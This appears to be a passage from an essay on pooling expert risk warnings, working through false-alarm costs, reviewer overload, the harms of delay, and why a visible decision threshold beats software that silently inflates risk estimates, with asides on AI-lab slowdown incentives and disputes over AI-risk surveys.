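AI companies face a related problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that many people in the industry think progress may have to slow down, but that no single company can slow down alone. A cautious company that stopped would lose ground to less cautious ones. This helps explain why the staff who signed the July statement asked for an international effort, not for their own employers to stop.

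### False alarms, fatigue and delay

Warnings can be worth acting on even when most are false. In the earlier example, 20 of 1,000 warnings were right. Suppose each of those 20 concerns a 20% risk of losing 1,000. A precaution that halves the risk saves an average of 100 in each case, or 2,000 in all. If the precaution costs 1, taking it for every warning costs 1,000, so it is worthwhile even though 98% of the warnings are false. If it costs 3, the total cost of 3,000 exceeds the savings.

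This calculation assumes that people respond to the last warning as carefully as to the first. Suppose instead that the minister's staff can examine only 50 warnings a year. Under the old system they receive 100, of which 5 are right, and by picking at random they find 2.5 of those on average. A new tool preserves more dissent and sends them 500, of which 10 are right. They now find only one on average, although twice as many correct warnings are on record. To prevent this, the tool would have to sort the warnings, for example by starting with severe dangers that are easy to check.

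False alarms also reduce trust. A minister who has evacuated a town three times for disasters that didn't happen will find it harder to do so a fourth time, even if the fourth warning is much better founded. Publishing a probability with each warning helps, because a warning of a 20% chance of disaster was not necessarily a mistake if no disaster follows.

Delay can also do harm, so it isn't always the cautious choice. Suppose the new plant would replace an old one that has a 1% risk of the same catastrophe. If the new plant's risk is 0.17%, as calculated with the logarithmic pool, waiting would leave people exposed to the greater danger. Waiting would be safer if the risk is 2.09%, the linear pool's result. In the disputes over tobacco and climate change, the side that denied the danger was the one that wanted delay, so a rule such as "when experts disagree, wait" would have helped cigarette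 makers.

### Should the tool itself lean toward caution?

Designers could build caution in, for example by giving warnings more space than reassurances or by raising the pooled probability of harm. One argument for doing so is that the usual alternatives, medians and ordinary extremizing, both reduce the influence of a lone warning. Other warnings never reach the person who decides, so a deliberate push toward caution might only make up for those losses.

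The main argument against having the software add caution is that the minister would count the same caution twice. Suppose all ten experts estimate the risk at 0.1%, and the software triples the figure to be safe. The minister sees 0.3%, which is above her threshold of 0.2%, so she buys the precaution, spending 1 to save 0.5 on average. Her threshold already reflects that the loss would be a thousand times the cost, and she can't correct for the tripling if she doesn't know about it.

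A tool with a built-in lean could also lose the trust of the people it most needs to reach. Surveys of AI risk already have this problem, because some readers judge the results, fairly or not, by who is behind the survey. O'Donovan and colleagues criticize the 2023 survey of AI researchers for asking about the probability of extinction, and note that the organization behind it focuses on existential risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* discusses the survey alongside the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. The survey's leader replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods.

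If skeptics decided that a panel's software favored alarm, they might stop taking part. The panel would then lose its reassuring minority view and the people most likely to find the mistake in a false warning. Ortutay and Sanders report that concern about AI currently crosses party lines in the United States, and a tool that seemed to favor one side could help make that concern partisan.

A better option is to build the caution into the decision threshold, where everyone can see it. Before reading any estimates, the minister would set the threshold by writing down what the precaution costs, how well it works and how large the loss would be. The software would then highlight every estimate across the threshold from the majority's. With a threshold of 0.2%, it would highlight the expert who says 20% on the original panel and the one who says 0.1% on the reversed panel. A critic who thinks the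 loss would be 100 instead of 1,000 could raise the threshold to 2% and see which dissents still matter.
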